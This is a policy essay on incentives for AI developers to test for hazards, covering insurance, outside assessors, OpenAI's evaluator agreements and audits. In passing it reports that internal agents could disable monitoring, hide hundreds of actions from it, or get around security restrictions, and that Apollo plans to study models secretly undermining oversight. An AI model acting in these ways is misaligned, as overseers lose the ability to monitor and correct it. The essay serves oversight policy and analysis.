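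A successful suit would give developers more reason to contain their tests. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports, including its finding that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring. Citing such reports could discourage developers from looking for these problems or publishing them. Taking away profits is also a weak penalty when the possible harm is much larger than the profit. If the firm in the original example lost only the $10 billion it earned from a hazardous release, it would have no reason to test, because an alarm would save it nothing.

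Compulsory insurance could make the firm pay for more of the risk before any harm occurs. Suppose the firm must insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer sets the premium after seeing the test result. If a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 comes back clean, the chance of a hazard is about 2.2% and a fair premium is about $4.3 billion, so the firm can release the system and keep $5.7 billion. If the test's sensitivity is only 0.3, the premium after a clean result is $14.4 billion, more than the release earns. The firm would therefore do best to buy the perfect test, as the planner would.

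But if the insurer charged the same premium whatever the test showed, the firm would have no reason to test, because the insurer would pay for any accident. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Trout calls insurers' influence on safety a *net regulatory effect* when it outweighs moral hazard. Insurers can base premiums on the risk, monitor their clients, make them pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover those that take too little care. Critics cite cases in which insurers undercharged to win customers, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

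An insurer would also have no history of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and might be unable to cover a loss of $200 billion. One reply is that it could insist on good tests without knowing the exact risk, just as it can refuse to insure a building that has no sprinklers. Trout proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would have no competitors offering cover with easier tests. He would also bar developers from using *pure captives*, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they would have little independence.

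### Bringing in outsiders

Outside assessors can test a system without waiting for the developer to decide that the test is worthwhile. Suppose an assessor gives the firm a free test with a sensitivity of 0.3, and this test and the firm's own miss hazards independently of each other. If the firm kept its own test at 0.3, the two would together detect 51% of hazards. But the firm gains less from its own test, because the assessor will already have found some of the hazards. It therefore chooses the sensitivity q that maximises 0.7 × 3q − 5q², which is 0.21. The two tests then detect about 45% of hazards together, which is still more than the 30% the firm would detect alone.

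From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried out this kind of work at OpenAI. CNA reports that they each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked this.

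The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, even with only two people and three weeks. In return for access, OpenAI got a 61-page report and the right to remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. METR and Redwood could not publish what it removed, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations.

Access is also of limited use without enough time and staff. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

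### The dispute over OpenAI's assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi sets out the terms of those agreements in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
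| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, with a broader study of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

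These studies could still teach outsiders a lot. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining oversight, and whether any model has tried to undermine it during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second study in early 2027, part of which would examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

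Critics say the agreements break the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Boise State Public Radio reports. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

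OpenAI replies that this is a first phase, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which asks for independent assessments of safety controls, but their published terms don't give outsiders anything close to an employee's access. METR's own standard from October is that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's present task is narrower than the one METR proposed.

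The larger problem is that these arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to accept narrow terms, and a developer can give the least access to the assessors who would find the most problems. The best argument for voluntary access is that it can start sooner than a law, and that the early studies show what a law should require. They may also show companies that it is safe to admit outsiders.

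Companies reasonably fear that assessors will carry their secrets to rivals. To prevent this during the summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the researchers and lent them devices that never left the building. These precautions protect secrets, although they probably slow the work. Informal contact between staff and outsiders is harder to protect. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors.

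### Making audits a duty

A law could require developers to accept outside audits, as in Illinois's Senate Bill 315. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt the Illinois measure along with the California and New York laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company might want such a rule because its competitors would face the same costs.

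An audit may still achieve little if it only checks whether a developer followed its own policy, because the developer could then test less by writing a less demanding policy. The auditor may also be reluctant to criticise a client. Dave and colleagues mention that evaluators can face a conflict of interest when developers pay them, and that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, payment and when to withdraw from a case. A law could go further by having a regulator choose the auditor and receive the full report, even when the public sees only a summary.

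Audits can also help enforce the minimum standards described earlier. If the law requires a sensitivity of 0.8, the firm in the original example gains $1.25 billion by secretly running its preferred test, which has a sensitivity of 0.3. If an audit would expose this one time in ten, the penalty must be above $12.5 billion to deter the firm. If assessors with better access would discover it half the time, a penalty just above $2.5 billion would be enough.
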